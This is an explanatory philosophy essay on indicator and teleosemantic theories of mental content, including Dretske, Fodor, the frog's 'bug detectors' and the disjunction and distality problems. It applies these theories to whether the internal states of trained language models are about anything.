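# Indicator and teleosemantic theories of mental representation, and what they say about trained AI systems

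## What a theory of mental representation has to explain

A mental representation is an internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. A belief that spring is coming is about the spring, and it is false if winter will last another two months. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, a term Franz Brentano revived in 1874 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, 2004). Intentionality is puzzling because the things that have it seem to be ordinary matter. When someone thinks that Saturn has forty-five moons, an example from Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), an arrangement of neurons inside a skull is somehow about objects more than a billion kilometres away.

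Two families of theory try to explain how a mental state can be about something. Indicator theories start from information. Roughly, they hold that a state is about whatever it reliably varies with. Teleosemantic theories start from biological function, and hold that a state is about whatever it, or the mechanism that uses it, was selected in the past to deal with. Philosophers worked out much of both in the 1980s, with people and animals in mind. The theories also bear on Alvin Plantinga's argument that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism has no reason left to trust their own beliefs. More recently, they have become relevant to whether the internal states of AI systems are about anything.

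### The frog

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded the activity of single fibres running from a frog's eye to its brain. They laid the frog on a cork platform, where it goes still, and placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of its eye. They used a magnet on the outside of the hemisphere to move small objects around on the inside. Earlier experimenters had mostly flashed spots of light, but this group wanted to show the frog the sort of thing it might eat or flee from.

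They found four main groups of fibres, each responding to a different feature of the image: standing contrast, the curved edge of a small dark object, moving edges, and dimming. The second group, which they named convexity detectors, made the paper famous among philosophers. Such a fibre fires when a dark object up to about three degrees wide moves into its patch of the visual field (a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree), and it keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to changes in the room's lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark shape. When they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it fired strongly, but when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, it stopped. They said they had been tempted to call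 these fibres "bug perceivers".

The frog's behaviour fits this. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will starve surrounded by food that isn't moving, and it will leap at any small moving object, including a dangled scrap of meat. Learning seems to contribute little at first. *Brain Mechanisms of Visual Localization by Frogs and Toads* describes froglets that turn and snap accurately at small moving prey just after metamorphosis, though as tadpoles they had never chased anything by sight.

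Philosophers usually simplify this to say that cells fire when a small dark thing moves past, and the frog snaps. The frogs in the 1959 recordings lay still, so the recordings connect the firing to the stimulus but not to the snapping. Later physiologists found no cell type in the retina of frogs or toads that responds to prey alone. The animals distinguish prey from other things beyond the retina, by combining the output of several cell types. The simplification is harmless in arguments that don't depend on exactly which cells are involved.

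The firing might be about flies, food, small dark moving things in general, or a pattern of shadow on the retina. It might also be about nothing, and be just one more link in a chain of causes, like the click of a thermostat. Philosophers have defended several of these answers and still disagree. Which one is right determines whether a frog that snaps at an experimenter's black disk has made a mistake. It has if the firing is about flies, but if the firing is about small dark moving things, then it was accurate and the frog was merely unlucky that the disk wasn't food.

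The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, here the burst of firing. The content is what the representation is about, or the condition under which it is accurate. A state misrepresents when its content is false on a given occasion. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The vehicle is some state of the person's brain, and its content is *cat*. The state misrepresents because it was aimed at the paper, which is not a cat.

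### Representation, content and belief

We can ask why the frog's firing should count as a representation at all and, if it does, what gives it one content and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the literature has tended to concentrate on the second question, about content, and neglect the first, about status. The neglect matters because almost everything correlates with something. Tree rings vary with rainfall, for example, but few people would say that a tree represents the weather. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) notes that, for a state to be a representation in the philosophical sense, tracking a feature of the world is usually not enough; the state must also play the right kind of role in the system that contains it.

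A theory also has to explain what distinguishes beliefs from other states that carry information. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that the mind has many states that carry information and help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed people a random pattern of black and white dots, one copy to each eye, with a section shifted sideways in one copy. They see that section in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual system must have measured the shift between the two images, yet they cannot report the measurement and believe only that some dots look nearer than others.

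Stich used such cases to identify two features that distinguish beliefs. People can ordinarily become aware of what they believe and say it. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield new conclusions. As far as anyone can tell, the firing of the frog's neurons leads to snapping and little else. So one could grant that the firing represents a fly and still deny that the frog believes anything about flies.

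The same gap exists for language models, which generate text by predicting it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model may answer correctly that Paris is the capital of France merely because it stores that information, which is not enough for belief. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if such models think at all, they move between thoughts by association and never by inference, which would leave them well short of what Stich requires. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a less demanding standard. They ask whether a model's internal state is accurate, coherent and uniform enough, and whether the model uses it to produce its output. They let a state meet these requirements by degrees and say nothing about awareness.

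### Four tests for a theory of content

*It must allow for error.* The simplest causal theory, on which a state R means that an F is present if and only if nothing but an F ever causes R, does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, whose belief that a cat is present is one day caused by a small fox. On the simple theory, her belief never meant *cat*, because foxes can cause it too. It meant *cat or small fox*, so it is true. Anything that causes a state is included in its content, so the state can never be mistaken. Jerry Fodor, who pressed the point, called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". On this theory, the frog's firing means *fly or black disk or scrap of meat*, so it is not an error when a disk or a scrap of meat causes it.

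*It must pick out one content.* A theory that allows for error may still fail to decide between several candidate contents, a problem called content indeterminacy. Choosing the candidate that correlates most strongly with the state does not solve it, as Shea (2013) explains in *Naturalising Representational Content*. A state that an animal uses to avoid predators may correlate loosely with predators and much more tightly with a pattern of shadow on the retina, yet the predator is the more plausible content. A state can also seem to be about predators when it signals only a small chance of one.

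*The theory must not use notions that are already mental.* This is most of what "naturalistic" means in this debate. Shea asks for illuminating explanatory connections between content and properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. He also asks that content depend on the physical facts, so that two worlds alike in every physical respect could not differ in what any state is about. He does not require that content be definable in the language of physics, a requirement most other sciences could not meet either.

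The ban prevents a regress. A sentence about Elvis has its meaning because speakers understand it in a certain way, and their understanding consists of thoughts. If those thoughts get their meaning from further thoughts that interpret them, Papineau observes, the explanation never ends. Some states must therefore have original intentionality, which is aboutness that they don't get from other states. Many philosophers locate it in consciousness. Papineau disagrees because states with the same conscious character could have represented something else, or nothing.

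Roderick Chisholm doubted that any naturalistic account could work. He argued that aboutness cannot be a physical relation between a state and its object, because the object need not exist. A child can love Santa Claus, but sunlight cannot fall on a nonexistent garden. The usual reply is that people build thoughts of unreal things from thoughts of real ones, as when they combine the thoughts of a horse and a horn to think of a unicorn. This reply has known difficulties, but naturalistic theories mostly set them aside and start with simple cases like the frog.

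*It must make content useful in explaining behaviour.* This is hard because a complete wiring diagram from the frog's retina to its tongue would account for each snap without mentioning flies, so it is unclear what labelling one of the nodes "fly" would add. Shea answers that the diagram leaves out how the frog deals with its surroundings. It doesn't explain why moving the tongue in just those circumstances gets the frog fed, and explaining that requires the relation between the internal state and the things outside. Egan disagrees in *Content is pragmatic*, a commentary on Shea's later book. She argues that cognitive science does not strictly need content, which serves only as a helpful gloss. If she is right, theories of content need not meet this requirement, but we also lose one of the better reasons for wanting such a theory.

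### What a heart is for

Teleosemantic theories are meant to pass the test of error by using an idea from biology, that a part can fail to perform its function even though nobody assigned it that function. A healthy heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and breed, so only pumping explains why hearts exist. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected-effects function, which is the effect that explains, through past selection, why things of its kind exist or persist.

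The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an influential version by Karen Neander from 1991. On her definition, the function of a body part is to do whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, through relatives as well as offspring) and so led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. A damaged part keeps its function. A pineal gland too injured to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why doctors can say that something is wrong with it. A part also need not perform its function often. As Papineau points out, nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but that is still their function. A function can also lapse. An emu's wings no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Defenders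 of the account add that such norms are only descriptive, so the fact that a heart is supposed to pump implies nothing about what anybody ought to do.

The definition requires selection to rule out cases that Larry Wright's earlier formula allowed. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z just when Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample that Wright conceded. A man grips a live electric pole and can't let go because of the current running through him. His grip conducts the current and persists because it does, so by Wright's formula its function is to conduct electricity. Requiring a history of selection excludes this case. The philosopher Robert Cummins developed a rival account that doesn't rely on history and identifies a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the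 whole system. Critics reply that, taken alone, this account doesn't adequately explain malfunction, which a theory of error needs.

Processes other than natural selection may also confer functions. Some philosophers include learning, conditioning, or competition among connections in a developing brain.

### How a network gets its internal states

An artificial neural network is a very large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Its parameters, mainly the strengths of the connections between units, normally stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the values the units take on as it processes a particular input. Very loosely, the parameters correspond to the frog's wiring and the activations to the firing of its neurons. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers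 transform these lists and move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "aardvark".

Training sets a model's parameters; engineers don't write them by hand. It starts from more or less random values and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the one wanted. For next-token prediction the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.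 Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters using chosen examples, human ratings or rewards for completing tasks. For instance, when people rate several answers to one prompt, training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answers they preferred.

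Engineers call the resulting internal encodings "representations", and Landau and Keren argue that the word is useful for engineering purposes without a theory of content behind it. Whether the encodings are also representations in the philosopher's sense is an old question, now applied to a new kind of system. The encodings are rich enough that researchers have recovered the board position from inside a network that plays Othello. They did this with probes, which are small models trained to read a given property off another network's activations. Researchers can also read and alter every activation, which gives them a degree of access to the vehicles of representation, the states that would carry the content, that nobody has had with a frog.

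A language model's history is difficult to compare with an animal's. The model has no ancestors that outbred their rivals and no genotype, so Neander's definition does not apply to it as written. But its parameters have their present values because of how earlier values affected the loss. This seems much like the way a trait can exist because of its effects, though philosophers disagree over whether it is enough to confer functions. Even if it is, the goal of training does not settle what the resulting states are about. Herrmann and Levinstein object to the inference that a system trained only to predict text can track only text. They note that evolution favoured genetic fitness, yet human beings came to track the truth, at least in some domains and some of the time. Plantinga disputes whether naturalists are entitled to claim even that about human beings.

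## Indicator accounts: representing as carrying information

Smoke in a forest means fire, and twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for about twelve years, whether or not anyone has agreed that they do. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and unlike a sentence, it can't be false. Someone can say "Colleen has measles" when she doesn't, but her spots, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, mean measles only if she has it. If she has an allergy instead, they meant an allergy all along. Indicator accounts try to explain thought in terms of natural meaning, so they have to show how thoughts can be false when natural meaning leaves no room for error.

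Dennis Stampe did much to start the modern debate with a 1977 paper in which he argued against the older idea that representations resemble what they represent. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. Perhaps causes also determine what thoughts are about, provided we can exclude the wrong causes. The wrong causes of a thought about dogs might include a fox in the fog, a dose of LSD, or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?"

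Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. A tree may fail to add a ring in a terrible year, but in normal weather the number of rings indicates its age. Fodor had two objections. First, suppose that in good light only dogs cause a certain brain state. It's unclear why the state should mean *dog* rather than *dog in good light*, or why it should still mean *dog* at dusk, when foxes also cause it. Second, even in perfect light, a dog affects the brain only through a pattern on the retina, which is just as normal a cause as the dog.

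### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske replaced causes with probabilities. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised the theory from his 1981 book. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

The vertical bar means "given", and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading, together with k, makes this certain and k alone does not. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer reading 72°F carries information about the temperature of the room it hangs in, because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. It carries no information about the temperature of the room next door, even if that room happens to be just as warm.

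The definition includes k because the same signal can carry more information for one receiver than for another. Suppose a chess player knows that the opponent's own pieces fill all but two of the squares the opponent's knight could have reached. Learning that the knight is not on one of those two squares gives the player the information that it is on the other. But knowledge is a mental notion, and a naturalistic theory can't use one without explaining it. Dretske replied that the definition could be applied again to the knowledge in k, and so on back to information that depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, objects that nobody seems to have worked out how to do this.

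Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal might give each of two facts a probability of 0.91 but give both together only 0.83. It would then carry the information that the first is so and that the second is so, but not that both are. Second, information could vanish along a chain. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable, although each link meets the 0.9 threshold. Dretske thought that copies of copies should preserve information, and called this the xerox principle. Third, he thought information should be good enough for knowledge. Someone who blindly draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

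An obvious objection is that almost nothing in nature makes anything else certain. Dretske answered that we always assess a signal against background conditions that we treat as fixed. The spring in a gauge could go slack, but we ignore this unless it is a real possibility, much as we ignore the air when we call a refrigerator empty. This deals with broken springs and perhaps with deceiving demons, but not with ordinary noise. Scarantino points out that children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so a ring doesn't make it certain that there is a visitor, even when the wiring is perfect. Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, made a similar objection from physics. Since the eighteenth century scientists have had a theory of errors that no one can eliminate, and a theory of information with no place for such errors doesn't fit scientific observation.

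### Information by degrees

A more forgiving view is that a signal carries information about a condition whenever it changes that condition's probability. A vervet monkey's eagle call makes an eagle more likely without making one certain. Scarantino measures the change as

log₂ [P(condition | signal) / P(condition)],

leaving out the background data for brevity. The result is in bits. A signal that doubles a probability carries one bit about the condition, a signal that halves it carries minus one, and a signal that makes no difference carries none.

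Brian Skyrms proposed that the informational content of a signal is the list of these numbers for all the states the world might be in. Scarantino thinks the list leaves out too much, because two signals about different matters could have identical lists, and because an animal needs to know how probable an eagle now is as well as how much more probable it has become. He would record the states, the changes and the final probabilities together. This describes well what someone could learn from a signal, but it isn't yet a theory of representation, and Scarantino doesn't offer it as one, since a record of how probabilities changed can't misrepresent an eagle.

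Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith went further and used such measures to pick out a single content. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher (2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, even when something else caused it on a given occasion. Eliasmith (2005) calls his version the statistical dependence hypothesis. On both views, a state represents whichever candidate has the strongest statistical connection to it, even if that connection is weak in absolute terms.

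### A cell, a fly and a pellet

A hypothetical frog meets a fly in 9% of moments, a drifting pellet in 1% and neither in the other 90%. One of its cells fires with probability 0.95 when either object is there and with probability 0.01 when neither is. In 10,000 moments, the cell fires 855 times at flies, 95 times at pellets and 90 times when neither is there, for a total of 1,040. Dividing each count by 1,040 gives the probability of a fly, a pellet or neither, given that the cell has fired.

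| What is present | Probability beforehand | Probability given firing | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.09 | 0.82 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Pellet | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Fly or pellet | 0.10 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.1 | −3.4 |

On Dretske's strict definition the firing carries neither the information that there is a fly nor the information that there is a fly or a pellet, because neither probability reaches 1. The graded measure gives the firing plenty of information about both, but exactly the same amount. The tie has a simple cause. By Bayes's theorem,

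P(fly | firing) / P(fly) = P(firing | fly) / P(firing).

The denominator on the right-hand side is the same for every candidate, so their ranking depends only on how likely the cell is to fire given each one. That probability is 0.95 for the fly, for the pellet and for the pair of them.

### Error

Strict information can't be false, so on its own it can't account for error. Comparative theories can allow for it. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats error as ordinary noise in a normally working system, and mentions a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose danger is present 1% of the time, and the animal's alarm state occurs 95% of the time when there is danger and 20% of the time when there isn't. More than 95% of its alarms are then false. The state still represents danger on Usher's view, because danger is what makes it most likely to occur.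 This is an improvement on strict information, since a nervous rabbit plausibly does represent danger and plausibly is wrong most of the time.

But it doesn't cover every kind of error. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, describe a predator that avoids bees and is fooled by droneflies, harmless insects that look like them. If both insects cause the predator's avoidance state 60% of the time, the comparison ends in a tie. If the dronefly is slightly better at causing the state, the state represents droneflies, and the predator flees from something it correctly represents as harmless prey. They add that content would depend on how common each insect is, so that killing some bees could change what the state represents. This objection seems less fair to a theory that ranks causes by how reliably each produces the state, because that reliability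 needn't change with the insects' numbers. The more serious problem for such a theory is that a mimic can produce the state as reliably as the bee does.

An error that never varies is even harder for indicator accounts to accommodate. People may represent objects as having an intrinsic heaviness, which nothing has, and so expect a boulder to be as hard to lift on the Moon as on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case from Angela Mendelovici, who argues that a theory of content should at least allow for it. An account that requires a state to vary with what it represents apparently can't allow for it, because there is no intrinsic heaviness for the state to vary with.

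Many scientists use the informational notion anyway. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine learning researchers fairly commonly call any internal state that carries information a representation. A successful probe shows at least that a network's activations carry information. The paper also illustrates the notion's limits with prism glasses that flip the image. Someone who puts them on will reach to the left for a cup on the right, and we'd naturally say that their visual system has misrepresented where the cup is, yet their visual states carry exactly as much information about the cup as anyone else's.

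### Why not "fly or pellet"?

How well an informational theory handles the disjunction problem depends a good deal on the measure it uses. If content were whatever is most probable given the firing, "fly" could never be a better candidate than "fly or pellet", because a disjunction is at least as probable as each of its disjuncts. In the example, the probability is 0.82 for "fly" and 0.91 for "fly or pellet", and "fly or pellet or falling leaf" would be at least as probable as "fly or pellet".

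It is better to rank candidates by how likely firing is when each is present. If pellets in the example caused firing only 60% of the time, the rate for "fly or pellet" would drop to about 0.92, the rate for flies would stay at 0.95, and the theory would correctly select the fly. But it would do so only because flies are the better stimulus. If an experimenter made a pellet that caused firing 99% of the time, the theory would select the pellet, and the frog would misrepresent every fly it ate.

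Robert Rupert's version avoids some of this by considering only natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. "Fly or pellet" isn't a natural kind, so it isn't a candidate for what a concept represents. The restriction is reasonable for concepts of natural kinds, but it excludes candidates that the statistics alone couldn't. The account can also give odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child who rarely recognises a pig but always thinks of one on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" If questions of that sort count as a kind, the child's concept of a pig might be about the question.

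Such questions also show that disjunction and error are separate problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that someone who thinks of dogs on hearing "What kind of animal is named Fido?" hasn't made a mistake, but we still need to explain why the thought isn't partly about the question.

### Why the fly and not the retina?

A fly casts a moving shadow on the retina, and the shadow makes the cell fire. Suppose that a fly or a pellet casts the right pattern 96% of the time, that the pattern appears 1% of the time when neither is there, and that the cell fires 99% of the time when the pattern is present and never when it is absent. These figures give almost exactly the firing rates we started with. Because the cell never fires without the pattern, its firing makes the pattern certain. On Dretske's strict definition, the cell therefore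 carries information about the frog's own retina, although it carried no information that a fly was there. The graded measure is also higher for the retina, with a ratio of about 9.5 against 9.1 for the fly.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, prove that this doesn't depend on the choice of numbers. Provided that the fly affects the cell only through the pattern,

P(firing | fly) = P(pattern | fly) × P(firing | pattern) + P(no pattern | fly) × P(firing | no pattern).

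The right-hand side is a weighted average of two firing rates, one with the pattern and one without. An average can't exceed the larger of the two rates, so the fly can never make firing more likely than the pattern does. Unless flies always cast the pattern, the fly makes firing less likely than the pattern does. Roche and Sober quote an example from Artiga and Sebastián about a region of the human brain that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. On the comparative theories, its activity would instead represent the activity of neurons in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing.

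One might reply that a fly can cast many different patterns, so no single pattern accompanies the firing as often as the fly does. Even if so, the fly may not be more probable than all the patterns joined with "or". The reply also relies on choosing the candidate that is most probable given the firing, and that measure always favours disjunctions.

A theory that solves one of these problems tends to fail on the other, and Roche and Sober show that this is quite general. They examined eight basic theories that assign content by causal and probabilistic relations alone, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could handle disjunction and some could handle distance, but none could handle both. They did find a peculiar measure, using squared probabilities, that passes both tests, but it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test and they don't recommend it. They don't think the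 whole programme is hopeless, because there are other measures to try. Still, failing their tests is a serious matter, because a theory could pass by giving the right answer on just one possible set of probabilities, however unrealistic.

### A period of learning

The proof does not rule out theories that use something besides probabilities, such as Dretske's 1981 theory. He distinguished the period when someone learns a concept from the time afterwards. Parents teach a child what a bird is by pointing out birds and things that are not birds, and by correcting mistakes. Eventually the child has a type of internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. Dretske held that this information fixes the content of the state from then on. If an aeroplane later triggers the state and the child says "bird", the state still means *bird*, and the child has made a mistake. Dretske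 compared the state to blue ink on a map, which means water even where the mapmaker has put it in the wrong place.

Dretske made two refinements that help choose between rival contents. First, he roughly identified content with the most specific piece of information a signal carries, since a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Second, he asked which properties a child learning a concept has become sensitive to. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample in a lesson about water also carries information about oxygen. But a child who has learned what water is won't apply the concept to rust or air, which also contain oxygen, and this is evidence that the concept is about water.

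Fodor's best-known objection is that no clear line separates learning from having learned. Children sometimes misuse a word for a long time before they use it reliably, and some learning never stops. He also asked what would have happened if a fox had wandered into a lesson about dogs. It might well have set off the child's new state, just as a fox does a week later, so it's hard to see why the child learned *dog* and not *dog or fox*. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach *dog* doesn't help, because that intention is itself a mental state with content, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

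The same thing happens with the frog's cell. If we remove every pellet from the training period, the probability of a fly given firing rises only to about 0.90, because the cell still sometimes fires at nothing. If we also remove those stray firings, the probability reaches 1. But the cell is no different, because it would still have fired at a pellet on any day of its training. Training doesn't help with distance either. Roche and Sober's proof implies that if the firing guarantees a fly, and flies affect the cell only through the retina, then the firing also guarantees the pattern on the retina. And froglets that snap accurately just after metamorphosis have had no training. The learning period looks most promising for concepts that people teach one another, but that is also where a teacher's intentions are hardest to keep out. Dretske later looked for a better foundation in biological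 functions.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own proposal did without teachers. He thought that the causes of a state are not all on an equal footing. Foxes cause *dog* thoughts only because people mistake them for dogs, so if dogs stopped causing those thoughts, foxes would stop too. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who learned to tell foxes from dogs would still think of dogs on seeing a dog. On this theory, a state X means *dog* if

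1. it is a law that dogs cause X;
2. anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do, and dogs would still cause X if the other things did not;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

Fodor needed the last condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A trained dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but salivating is not a thought about food.

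Fodor's answer to the disjunction problem is ingenious and fits many human mistakes, but it fits the frog's cell less well. The cell responds to pellets and flies in the same way, so the dependence presumably runs both ways, and a change that stopped the cell from responding to either would stop it from responding to the other. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised the same difficulty about human thought with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called jade. For those people, neither mineral's power to cause the thought was more basic than the other's, so on Fodor's conditions the thought could mean neither jadeite nor nephrite. It couldn't mean jade either, because the thought's connection to jade and its connections to the two minerals depend on each other.

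Adams and Aizawa also pointed out that a well-placed electrode could produce almost any brain state, whether or not dogs have ever produced it. Its ability to do this doesn't depend on dogs, so the second condition fails for nearly every state we might want to call a representation.

Fodor's theory also has a problem with distance, which he discussed himself. Suppose dogs cause X only through a single visual pattern. Breaking the link between the pattern and X would also break the link between dogs and X. But if dogs came to look different, they would no longer cause X, while the old pattern still would. The pattern's link to X is therefore more basic, so on this theory X means the pattern. In reality, dogs cause X through many visual patterns, as well as barks and smells, and each could cause X without the others. In that case, there may be no basic link, and so no meaning for X on this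 theory.

The deepest objection, which several critics have made, is that the dependence itself needs explaining. X is some set of chemical events in the brain, and it would be strange if foxes could cause those events only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that X means *dog* and that foxes remind us of dogs or look like them. But Fodor can't use this explanation, because the dependence was supposed to explain why X means *dog*. Unless someone can explain the dependence without mentioning content, it may be a consequence of having thoughts about dogs rather than what makes them about dogs.

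### Why 7 + 5 = 12 carries no information

Informational accounts have a different difficulty with propositions that could not have been false. The probability that 7 + 5 = 12 is 1 given any signal, which meets the first half of Dretske's definition, but it is also 1 given k alone, which violates the second half. So no signal, and no brain state, carries the information that 7 + 5 = 12. The graded measures give the same result. Nothing can raise a probability that is already 1, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0 bits.

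Dropping the second half of the definition would make things worse, because every state, including the frog's firing and the rings in a stump, would then carry the information that 7 + 5 = 12, along with every other truth of arithmetic. False beliefs about arithmetic are no easier to account for. A child may believe that 7 + 5 = 13, but the probability that 7 + 5 = 13 is 0 on any evidence, so no state of the child can make it more likely.

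Dretske restricted his account of knowledge to things we perceive that might have been otherwise, so he did not claim it covered arithmetic. Causal theorists face a related problem, since numbers don't seem to cause anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically reply that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a state to have content, and that thoughts about addition may get their content another way, perhaps from their role in reasoning. This reply is fair, but it means that informational accounts are at best part of a theory of content, and Plantinga uses this gap in his argument against naturalists.

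## When indicating becomes a function: Dretske and Neander

A car's fuel gauge carries information about much besides fuel. *Naturalizme Karşı Evrimsel Argüman II* (Plantinga, 2023), the Turkish translation of a 2011 paper, lists the air in the tank, the air pressure, the altitude, the temperature, the voltage across a circuit and the force on the bolts that hold the tank to the chassis. The gauge's function is to indicate fuel, so nobody would say that it represents the bolts. Dretske built his later theory on this idea, holding that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

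This makes error possible. If the float in the tank sticks, the needle may stay at "full" after the fuel has run out. The needle then no longer indicates the fuel level, but doing so is still its function, so it misrepresents the tank as full.

The fuel gauge, however, got its function from the intentions of the engineers who designed it. A naturalistic theory needs a source of functions that doesn't presuppose thoughts or intentions. Dretske considered natural selection and learning.

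### The magnetic bacteria

Some ocean bacteria that can't thrive in oxygen contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which act like compass needles. In the Northern Hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down to the mud, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. In a 1986 paper, Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be an example. The magnets' function was apparently to indicate where the oxygen-free water was, and near the bar magnet they pointed the wrong way.

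But Dretske saw that the magnets' function could also be described as indicating magnetic north, or just the direction of the local magnetic field. They had indicated the local field correctly, so on that last description the bacterium died without making a mistake. The history of selection doesn't seem to favour one description over another, because the magnets helped earlier bacteria find oxygen-free water *by* indicating the direction of the field. The fly and the shadow on the frog's retina raise the same difficulty. A second sense wouldn't remove it, because if the bacterium could also find the mud by detecting dim light, its internal state might have the function of indicating *magnetic north or dim light*.

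In 1986 Dretske answered by requiring a capacity for learning. A dog may learn to expect its owner at the sound of a car, then at footsteps on the path, then at the jingle of keys. Because it could go on learning new signs, its state can't represent a fixed set of them joined by "or", but the owner remains the same throughout. Barry Loewer objected that the set becomes fixed when the animal dies. Dretske might have replied by counting signs that the animal could have learned but didn't, though Loewer was unsure that this would work. The requirement also implies that a creature that can't learn can't misrepresent anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that seems to exclude the states that inborn perceptual systems produce. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content, which left him without an explanation of how inborn perception can be about distant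 things.

Plantinga notes in passing that something seems to be wrong with the biology in Dretske's example, and cites a 2006 paper in *Science* by Sheri Simmons on south-seeking magnetic bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere. A bacterium there that simply followed its magnets south would swim up, towards the oxygen. So either the magnets of these bacteria do something other than guide them to the mud, or they do it in a more complicated way. Dretske's philosophical point survives, since he needed only a possible creature that fits his description. But if content depends on what the magnets did for earlier bacteria, we need biological research to find out what the content is.

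### The bird and the red spot

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske gave learning a different role. He wanted to know how beliefs could explain what people do if neuroscience explains it too. For example, Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there, but his legs also move because nerves make his muscles contract.

Dretske's solution relies on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate with a friend's garage door. The door opens as the day warms up because the heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The heat is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat is connected to the garage door rather than the furnace or the doorbell. The structuring cause is whatever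 led to that connection, which might be the friend's wish to cool the house, let the dog out in warm weather, or play a joke.

Dretske treated behaviour as a process in which an internal state C causes a bodily movement M. Neuroscience explains what triggers C and how C produces M. He thought beliefs help explain why the animal came to be organised so that C produces M rather than some other movement.

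His theory is easiest to follow with a bird that learns to peck at a red spot. At first the bird pecks aimlessly, at the red spot, at a black spot and at the bars of its cage. It already has an internal state C that indicates a red spot in front of it, but C doesn't yet make it peck. Then an experimenter starts to reward it for pecking the red spot, and before long it pecks at little else. C now causes pecking. If C had indicated black spots instead, pecking when C occurred would have earned the bird nothing, and C would not have gained control of its pecking. So C causes pecking partly because C indicated red spots. Dretske held that C thereby acquires the function of indicating red spots, and so comes to represent them. In general, for learned states,

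C represents F if and only if learning recruited C to cause some movement because C indicated F.

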